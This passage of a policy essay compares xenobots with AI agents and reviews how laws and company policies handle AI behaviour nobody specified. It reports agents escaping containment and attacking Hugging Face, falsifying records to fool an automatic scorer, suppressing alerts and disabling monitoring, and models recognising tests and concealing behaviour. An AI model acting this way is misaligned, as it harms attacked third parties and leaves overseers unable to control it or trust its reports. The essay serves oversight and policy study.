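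Levin told Thought Economics that if people do not know what six lines of bubble sort will do, they should be very humble about a model with a trillion parameters. He is right that a person can read every line of a program without knowing everything it does. But the sorting study cannot show how many surprises a larger system will contain, or whether any will matter. Every mixture of methods still finished the sort when all the methods sorted in the same direction. The sort failed when the researchers set one method to sort upwards and the other downwards, a conflict they had specified themselves.

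### Whether any of these systems has goals

Whether a sorting program has goals depends largely on how "goal" is defined. Zhang and colleagues use the word for a target state that a system has some ability to reach despite obstacles, and by that definition a thermostat has one. López-Díaz and Gershenson (2026), in *A Matter of Time*, object to definitions of agency that require only a preferred state, because even a flame or a hurricane can be stable. They would say an organism has agency only when it also adjusts how it deals with its surroundings in anticipation of what might happen. They cite a complaint that biologists sometimes label behaviour they do not yet understand "agency", in a way that no experiment could disprove.

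Their objection is to a way of defining agency, regardless of who uses it, and it applies well to the sorting program. The program puts the numbers in order, but nothing in it anticipates anything or keeps the program itself in existence.

In *Why We Fear Diverse Intelligence Like AI*, Levin replies to critics that words such as "machine" and "learning agent" are tools for dealing with a system, and that people should find out by experiment which work best. This test is reasonable, but to pass it, the language of goals has to predict something that an ordinary explanation would miss. In the sorting study, differences in speed explained most of the result. Levin also attributes much of the resistance to fear and insecurity, which may be true of some critics but does not answer their arguments.

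Levin's colleagues are more cautious about xenobots. In the essay by Blackiston and colleagues, Sam Kriegman writes that xenobots sometimes seem to decide to turn around, or to take an interest in an object and examine it repeatedly. But he knows of no mechanism that would let the xenobots reported so far use what they sense to guide their movement. A bundle of motors with no senses can behave the same way when something tips it into a new position. He warns against inferring an ability from behaviour alone, though he thinks future xenobots might have senses that guide them.

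In an essay, Douglas Blackiston, who worked on xenobots, compares their moving parts to wind-up toys. He says biologists had known for decades that such tissue can swim, and that he would not claim to have found anything unexpected in the way it moves. He adds that the team produced replication by manipulating these predictable movements, and that the process was fragile and needed careful adjustment by the researchers. His account is rather different from the view that the cells have agendas of their own.

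Kriegman's warning is useful for AI too. A chatbot that writes about wanting to survive may only be continuing a familiar kind of text, and a polite chatbot may still have a harmful disposition. But an overseer often doesn't need to know whether an AI system really wants anything. People can describe the attack on Hugging Face as goal-directed, and try to prevent another attack, without deciding whether the agents have minds.

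### Xenobots and AI compared

Even if xenobots and AI models are surprising for similar reasons, they differ greatly in what can happen next:

| Feature | Xenobots so far | AI models and agents |
|---|---|---|
| Copying | Up to four generations, and only with a supply of loose frog cells | Anyone who has the weights can make exact copies |
| Lifespan | About two weeks at most | No natural limit |
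| Dependence on a laboratory | Researchers have to supply the cells and keep the water clean | Models need computers and electricity, but not necessarily the developer's |
| Speed of spread | At least five days for each generation | People put LLaMA's weights on several websites within a week |
| Access to internals | Researchers can measure cells and genes, but cannot rewind a living body | Developers can read and change every weight, but cannot explain most of what they find |
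| Pursuit of goals | No known link between sensing and movement | Agents can plan and carry out long tasks |
| Recognition of being tested | None known | Some models sometimes recognise a test |

The first four rows show why an unexpected ability to replicate was harmless in xenobots. But a copied AI model is as capable as the original, whereas the spherical xenobots produced smaller and smaller offspring, and suitable computers are much easier to find than dishes of loose frog cells. The most capable AI models do need expensive hardware, and a model's weights do nothing until somebody or something runs them. These limits depend on who owns the computers and how well the owners guard them, while the limits on xenobots came from the frog cells themselves.

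AI developers have better access to the internals of their systems than xenobot researchers do. A developer can save an exact copy of a model, strengthen a single feature and see what changes, whereas biologists cannot save a living xenobot and start again from the same state. Understanding a model's internals is much harder than accessing them. Amodei reported that Anthropic had found over 30 million features in a medium-sized model, but believed that even a small one might contain a billion or more concepts. On those figures, the researchers had found at most about 3% of the concepts in the medium-sized model.

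Partial understanding can still be useful. Amodei describes a trial in which one group deliberately gave a model a flaw and several other teams found it, some using tools that examine the model's internals. However, the teams knew there was a flaw to find, which a developer checking a new model does not. Amodei also has a commercial interest in these methods, since he hopes they will give Anthropic an advantage. He wants them to reliably detect most problems in models by 2027.

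The last row shows the most serious difference for anyone hoping to apply the xenobot team's methods to AI. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, reported that models sometimes recognised that they were being tested and were then less likely to act covertly.

A xenobot may behave differently in a pond than in the lab because its surroundings differ, but it has no known ability to recognise a test and behave better during it. Researchers who make small changes to xenobots and observe the results can therefore mostly trust what they see. An AI model, however, could appear safe after every small change because it recognised each test. Amodei compares relying on outward behaviour to asking people whether they are terrorists, which may reveal something but is not reliable.

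Developers can reduce this problem by making tests resemble ordinary use, as OpenAI did when it replayed old conversations. They can also look inside the model, where a disposition may be visible even when the model's answers are good. Neither method has a counterpart in the xenobot experiments, because the researchers had no reason to suspect concealment.

### Which inferences survive

Some lessons carry over because they do not depend on what a system is made of. For example, new surroundings can bring out new behaviour in unaltered parts, as loose frog cells did in the spherical xenobots. People testing an AI agent should therefore vary its tools, its instructions and the other agents around it, as well as the test questions. The xenobot makers' warning about automatic scoring also applies to AI training.

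Inferences about danger are much weaker. The good safety record of xenobots is not evidence that AI is safe, because AI models lack the short life and the need for loose cells that kept xenobot replication under control. Replication in xenobots also doesn't make AI systems more likely to copy themselves. To copy its weights to another computer, an agent needs access and the ability to use it, and experiments on frog cells provide no evidence about either. Levin's claim about hidden motivations cannot carry over to AI until somebody establishes it for xenobots or sorting programs.

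Biobots could still be a good place to practise looking for behaviour that nobody has listed. Researchers who measured all the RNA in neurobots found active vision genes they had no particular reason to expect, and developers could search the internals of AI models in a similarly open-ended way. But researchers cannot use present-day xenobots to learn how to catch misconduct that stops when a system recognises a test. They will have to learn that from AI models, under tighter containment than OpenAI's agents had in July 2026.

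## Whether present rules catch behaviour that nobody specified

Tighter containment costs money and slows research, so laboratories and AI developers may not adopt it unless somebody can make them. To find out whether a law, a review procedure or a company policy gives anyone that power over behaviour nobody specified, one can ask what triggers it, whether someone must have named the behaviour in advance, how soon people have to act after the first sighting, and whether they can stop or reverse the system. As of December 2026 the answers are roughly these:

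| Instrument | Trigger | Must someone have named the behaviour? | Speed after a first sighting | Power to stop or reverse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US and EU rules on genetic modification | Altered genetic material | No | Review comes before the work | Yes, but not over biobots with unmodified genomes |
| US and EU rules on cell therapies | Intended use in patients | No | 7 or 15 days for serious, unexpected reactions in trials | Regulators can halt a trial |
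| EU rules on invasive species | A listed species, including *Xenopus laevis* | No | Eradication measures within three months of notification | Yes, though it is unclear whether xenobots count |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Intended purpose | Partly | Usually 15 days, once the duties apply | Authorities can order a recall |
| EU AI Act, most capable general-purpose models | High general ability, presumed above 10²⁵ training operations | No | "Without undue delay" | The Commission can require a recall |
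| California's SB 53 | More than 10²⁶ training operations | Mostly, by type of incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | No |
| New York's RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Similar to California's | Mostly, by type of incident | 72 hours | No |
| OpenAI's and Anthropic's thresholds | A listed dangerous ability | Yes | When the company decides | Yes, while the company controls the weights |
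| General law on nuisance and unfair business | Conduct that endangers or misleads the public | No | Months | A court can order changes |

The rules for cell therapies do best, but they apply only to products meant for patients.

### Biobots with an unmodified genome

Laboratory biosafety rules in the United States and the EU mostly apply to genetic modification. The National Institutes of Health, the main American funder of medical research, requires the institutions it supports to review work with recombinant or synthetic nucleic acids, meaning DNA or RNA that people have spliced together or manufactured. EU rules cover organisms whose genetic material has been altered in a way that does not happen through mating or natural recombination. The makers of the replicating xenobots rearranged frog cells without changing their genes, so neither set of rules covers what they did.

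The biosafety rules could have applied if the team had added a gene that made the cells glow, even though glowing has nothing to do with whether a xenobot copies itself. Altered genes are a sensible warning sign when new behaviour comes from genes, but in biobots it comes from how the cells are arranged and what surrounds them.

Some rules apply regardless of the genome. An anthrobot put into a patient would be a medical product in both jurisdictions, because its makers would have processed the cells heavily and given airway cells a job they do not do in the body. If a trial produced a serious suspected reaction that was "unexpected", meaning not listed in the trial's reference documents, whoever ran the trial would have to report it within 15 days, or 7 if it was fatal or life-threatening. These deadlines apply because the reaction was not listed, which is the reverse of how most AI rules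 work.

The EU's regulation on invasive species could also matter, since *Xenopus laevis* has been on its list since August 2024. People may not keep, breed or release a listed species without a permit, and the definition includes parts of an animal that might survive and then reproduce. Today's xenobots cannot reproduce without a supply of cells, so the regulation probably doesn't cover them, but it might cover a biobot that could find its own building material. The listing was meant for frogs, and I know of no authority that has decided whether it applies to biobots.

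Animal-welfare law does little to catch unspecified behaviour in xenobots. The EU directive on laboratory animals covers frogs only from the stage when tadpoles can feed themselves, and xenobot cells come from embryos younger than that. American animal-care committees review how the frogs are treated.

That leaves universities and journals to fill the gap. In *Ethics and responsibility in biohybrid robotics research*, Mestre, Astobiza and colleagues (2024) found 1,648 publications on machines that combine living and engineered parts. Only 11 mentioned ethics in the title, abstract or keywords, and only 5 of those were relevant. The paper calls existing research ethics procedures necessary but not sufficient, and proposes ethics statements in papers, review boards adapted to this research, and an international framework for research and use.

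An ethics statement takes little effort, but it can cover only what its writers imagine, and it has no power to stop the work. A review board has more power but faces a difficulty that Mestre and colleagues themselves describe: no quantitative laws predict how living cells will interact, and two biohybrid robots made by the same process may turn out different. Kamm, Bashir and colleagues (2018) write in *Perspective* that the collective behaviour of cells is predictable in principle, but that the ability to predict it is still at an early stage.

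A board could approve the conditions of an experiment, such as how long the biobots live, how many share a dish and what else the dish contains, because their behaviour is too hard to predict for it to approve a full list. It could then require the researchers to seek approval again before changing any of these conditions. Reviewing every new ingredient, however, would be the kind of cumbersome procedure that Mestre and colleagues warn against. A short notice to the board might be enough for biobots that die within two weeks.

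### The EU AI Act

For most AI systems, the EU AI Act sets duties by intended purpose, which is the use the provider describes in its instructions and sales material. Software for ranking job applicants is therefore high-risk, while software for recommending films is not. Providers of high-risk systems must also consider unintended uses, but only misuse they can reasonably foresee. These duties do not apply yet, because an amendment postponed them to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others, as The National Law Review reported in July 2026.

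The Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, and the strictest apply to those with "systemic risk". It presumes that a model is capable enough to qualify if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The provider must test such a model, reduce the risks it poses, protect it from theft and report serious incidents. The definition of systemic risk includes "actual or reasonably foreseeable" harm to health, safety or society, so harm that has happened counts even if nobody could have foreseen it. The Act also defines a serious incident by its result, such as a death or serious damage to property, regardless of what the model did to cause it.

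Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself, and fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also require the provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, though a recall cannot retrieve weights that other people have downloaded.

The Act is weakest before a model or system goes on the market, because it excludes research, testing and development during that period. But providers of the most capable models are supposed to manage risk throughout a model's life, so lawyers can argue about how far the exclusion covers internal tests of a model that a company is preparing to sell.

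### American state laws

The United States has no general federal law on frontier models. State legislators have taken up the subject in California with SB 53, in New York with the RAISE Act and in Illinois with SB 315. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026), the main attempts to override state AI laws have been an executive order, a White House framework and a proposed agency statement, none of which is a statute.

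California's law has been in force since January 2026. It covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and its strictest requirements apply to those with annual revenue above $500 million, which must publish and follow a plan for dealing with catastrophic risks. A risk is catastrophic if a single incident of certain kinds could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion of damage. These kinds include a model evading its developer's control and a cyberattack that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight. Both descriptions are broad enough to include behaviour that nobody specified.

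The duty to report is much narrower. A developer has to tell the state about a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it, and there are four kinds:

- Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, and death or injury results.
- A catastrophic risk comes about and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of a model, and death or injury results.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

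Only the last of these lets the state learn of a dangerous tendency before it hurts anyone, and it is limited to deception. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, but the law doesn't let any official order a model switched off. The final version of New York's RAISE Act closely follows California's approach and shortens the reporting deadline to 72 hours.

### Company thresholds

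OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy both list dangerous abilities and require stronger safeguards when a model gains one. In September 2026 OpenAI announced that its model Astra was the first to reach the "Critical" level in cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* explains that such a model, with the right tools and access, can find unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step.

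A threshold like this works well if somebody has named the right ability and can test for it, as OpenAI had done for hacking. But a test of ability doesn't measure how likely a model is to use that ability unasked. A model that can break into computers but never does so without permission may be less dangerous than a weaker one that tries whenever a task is hard, yet a test of ability alone would rate the first model as more dangerous.

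The companies also write these policies and can change them. Semafor reported in February 2026 that Anthropic had dropped its pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. OpenAI was rewriting its framework by August, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). A company ought to revise its rules when it learns from an incident, but the same freedom lets it relax a rule that has become expensive to follow.

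### Two cases

When the makers of the spherical xenobots replaced artificial particles with loose frog cells, they altered no genes and treated no patients. No rule in the table would have required them to tell anyone outside the laboratory that the xenobots had begun to replicate, and the public learned of it through a scientific paper. Ethics experts had reviewed the research, but the same rules could also let replication go unreported in a longer-lived biobot that lacked the natural limits that kept the xenobots' replication harmless.

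The attack on Hugging Face is a harder case. It happened during an internal test, so it is arguable whether the EU's duties applied. It caused no deaths or injuries and far less than $1 billion in damage, so California's rules could cover it only as deception of the developer. METR's investigators found falsified records, but the falsifications were small and aimed at the automatic scorer. A lawyer could argue either way about whether they showed a materially higher catastrophic risk.

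Even if the attack clearly qualified, the reporting deadline would have begun too late. Here is when a report would have been due if the clock had started at different sightings:

| Sighting in 2026 | Due within 72 hours | Due within 15 days |
|---|---|---|
| Late May: a team sees an agent using the message board | By about 3 June | By about 15 June |
| 27 June: a security alert leads staff to the board | 30 June | 12 July |
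| 20 July: OpenAI connects its agents with the attack | 23 July | 4 August |

Neither state's law would have required a report of the sighting on 27 June, because messages between agents are not an incident under either one. If the laws had covered it, a 72-hour deadline would have given a regulator 11 days' notice before the agents broke in on 11 July, while California's 15-day deadline would have expired the day after the break-in. Faster reporting would therefore help only if the law also covered early signs, and regulators would then receive many reports about conduct that leads to nothing.

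### California's lawsuit

California found a law to use, although it was not written for unexpected AI behaviour. On 16 November 2026, Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI, alleging a public nuisance and a breach of the state's Unfair Competition Law (CBS News, *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*). The state wants the court to order monitoring and secure testing, and seeks $2,500 for each violation (Bonk, 2026, *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident*). It also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the practices it complains of (Associated Press, 2026, *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*).

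The suit depends on the difference between what was foreseen and what was foreseeable. Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) quotes Bonta's office calling the attack "entirely foreseeable", on the grounds that OpenAI chose to test models it knew to be dangerous, in a flawed environment and without proper oversight. Hugging Face's chief executive had called the attack "very weird and unprecedented". Both could be right if nobody predicted that hundreds of agents would join an attack on that company, but a careful developer should have expected some kind of escape. General law can therefore apply to behaviour that nobody designed or predicted, provided a court thinks the developer should have guarded against something like it.

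OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a challenge that every major AI laboratory has identified. That may be a fair complaint about unequal treatment, but it hardly suggests that the danger was unforeseeable. The state's claims are still allegations. It filed them 128 days after the break-in, so a lawsuit can punish and deter but is far too slow to contain such an incident.

### The pauses of 2026

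The developers acted fastest. OpenAI announced on 18 August that it had paused some training, according to ABC News' *OpenAI pauses some AI training after autonomous cyberattack* (2026). Axios reported that the pause lasted two weeks. On 20 September, a model in training found a gap in the network filter and reached the internet. OpenAI then halted the training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days, according to *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a report on the Chinese technology site IT之家. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* reports that the company also held back a model called GPT-6.1 Astra.

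People who consider emergent behaviour manageable can cite OpenAI's much faster reaction the second time. In July, OpenAI took nine days to recognise the attack as the work of its own agents. In September, its monitoring flagged the escape within 15 minutes, and a person began to review the alert three minutes later, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. When OpenAI replayed the July records through the new system, the system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped and more than 30 hours before they broke into Hugging Face. The September alert is better evidence than the replay because it concerned a new attack rather than a known one.

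OpenAI has since built a tool called Control Room, which its *Safety* news page lists under 9 November. IT之家 reports that the tool can stop research models from producing more output within 35 seconds of a command, and that it is built into the system that runs the models, so individual projects do not have to build their own switch. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) had reported in September that a kill switch failed. Like a trading halt, such a switch works even if nobody predicted the behaviour, but it cannot undo what an agent has already done on somebody else's computer.

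Those who see a distinct problem can reply that OpenAI paused both times after a model had escaped. The company announced the August pause 38 days after the break-in, and the September escape happened about a month later, through a different gap. No law in the table required either pause, and OpenAI decided when each one ended.

Anthropic's pause may be an exception. The company delayed the first stage of training for new frontier models by six weeks and said it made the decision independently of any safety incident, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), which relays reporting by TechCrunch. If that is true, a developer can pause training without first observing a problem, though outsiders have only the company's statement as evidence of its reason.

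### Releasing slowly and watching closely

Several proposed reforms do not require anyone to name the behaviour beforehand, and releasing a model in stages is among the simplest. Suppose a model does something harmful in one conversation in 100,000. A first stage of 10,000 conversations has only about a 10% chance of showing it. A second stage of 300,000 has about a 95% chance, and would on average include three cases. Going straight to a billion conversations could have produced 10,000 cases. Staged release accepts a small amount of real harm instead of relying on prediction. This is worthwhile if people notice each case and can recover from it, but not if a single case could be a catastrophe.

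It also starts too late to help with a test like the one in July. OpenAI now says it reviews safety at each stage from training onwards and asks for a "safety case", an argument with evidence that a model is safe enough to proceed. IT之家 reports that the company expects this to slow its releases. A safety case puts the burden of proof on the developer, but its author still has to decide which dangers it should cover.

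The burden of monitoring is easier to measure. Constantin puts the computing overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20%. If that means 20% on top of the original work, a company with a fixed supply of computers can do only about 83% as much of that work as before (1/1.2 ≈ 0.83). A competitor that skips monitoring avoids this loss, which is a reason to require monitoring of every company.

Developers cannot assume that monitoring will keep working as models improve. According to a lawsuit described by the Associated Press, OpenAI reported in October that agents used inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring. The suit also cites OpenAI research that found more capable models harder to supervise.

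### Letting outsiders in

In November 2026 OpenAI signed agreements with four outside evaluators: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the evaluators will have access to saved versions of models, source code, training data, monitoring systems and staff. Apollo Research will examine whether models could secretly work against their developers, a danger people have already identified, and whether existing safeguards would detect it. Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own tests, so it has a better chance of finding behaviour that nobody has specified.

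In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger thezvi welcomes the agreements but says they fall short of a pledge by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, to give evaluators the same access as employees. Apollo's team has six people and four months. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, including evidence for its conclusions, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. The team also cannot publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or the team establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses, Apollo may say so.

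These terms protect real trade secrets, and it helps readers to know that something is missing. But conversations with employees are where an outsider might have heard about the message board before the July attack, and Apollo is least free to publish what it learns from them.

In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Ball (2025) proposes a more permanent system of outside checks. Government would authorise private bodies to certify developers that meet a heightened standard of care. Developers could opt in, and those that did would be protected from lawsuits over harm customers cause by misusing their models. Ball thinks competing certifiers would be better funded than a single government regulator and would adopt new technology faster.

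Developers might choose the most lenient certifier, and Ball relies on government oversight to prevent that. The proposal would leave developers open to lawsuits over an incident like the July attack, since no customer was involved. That is probably a strength, because developers would still have a reason to prevent behaviour that nobody asked for.

### Choosing a trigger that does not go out of date

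Ball also argues that regulators should cover companies rather than individual models. Developers now update models almost weekly, and a threshold based on training computation missed some of the first "reasoning" models, which gained much of their ability in later training. He adds that today's most advanced models will soon be ordinary, so a fixed threshold will eventually catch small firms. Anderljung and colleagues worried instead that better methods would let dangerous models stay below the threshold. Both problems can occur at once. A rule for companies avoids much of the difficulty and would include internal tests, though somebody still has to decide which companies it covers.

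OpenAI has suggested a different measure, perplexity, alongside other tests. It shows how well a model predicts text, and one can calculate it from the average loss L:

perplexity = e^L.

A fall in loss from 2.0 to 1.9 lowers perplexity from about 7.4 to 6.7. InfoCom reports that developers would have to show they had adequate safeguards before a model passed an agreed limit. The limit would apply whatever the model could do, so nobody would have to name an ability in advance. But these measures are smooth averages, which do not show an overseer which abilities have appeared. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that the figures are hard to compare between laboratories and miss gains from step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI did not specify who would enforce the limits.

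Ning and Ding (2026), in *Beyond Tools and Persons*, propose classifying AI systems by what they do instead of their intended purpose. A customer-service chatbot may become somebody's therapist, and a cleaning robot may become an old person's main companion, with no change to the product. Regulators would reassess a system after a major update, after a period such as 12 months, or when users report that its role has changed. These are good triggers because none of them depends on predicting correctly at the start how the system will be used.

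The categories fit this problem less well. Ning and Ding give most weight to a system's relationships with people, and put software that reasons well but has no body or social role in their lowest category. OpenAI's agents in July would probably have been in that category, along with recommendation programs. Systems in the middle category would gain some protection from arbitrary deactivation, which could hinder an overseer who needs to switch one off before anybody understands what it is doing. Ning and Ding acknowledge that nobody has validated their scores, that companies might design products to stay in a lower category, and that systems that don't deal with people may need different definitions.

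A simpler change to incident reporting could borrow from drug trials. A developer could publish how it expects a model to respond to obstacles, then report any serious departure, whether or not it caused harm. Regulators would have to define "serious" narrowly enough to avoid too many reports. A developer might also write the description so broadly that nothing counted as a departure, which is a reason to have outsiders check it.

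### What Congress may do

The main bill in Congress is the FRONTIER Act, introduced in July 2026. It would cover developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The original version would stop states from adding duties on risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. One of its sponsors, Lori Trahan, now wants to let states keep stricter laws. Lau, Frame and colleagues report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026) that her new version would also expand incident reporting and require audits when AI systems help build new models with little human involvement.

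Whether states can keep regulating AI matters for behaviour that nobody has seen yet. Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah, objected to a proposed three-year block on state rules because "three years is a lifetime in AI" (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). Matt Schruers, who heads a technology trade group, replied that conflicting state rules are costly, especially for small businesses. A federal minimum would let states respond to unexpected behaviour but would leave some of that inconsistency.

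Faster reports will achieve little if the people who receive them cannot act. Lau and colleagues mention a proposal from a group of business leaders to let government halt the deployment of AI models that pose a catastrophic risk. That power would not cover internal tests unless Congress extended it to models in development. Today, a California official who learned of another secret message board during a test could ask the developer to stop, or ask a judge to order it.
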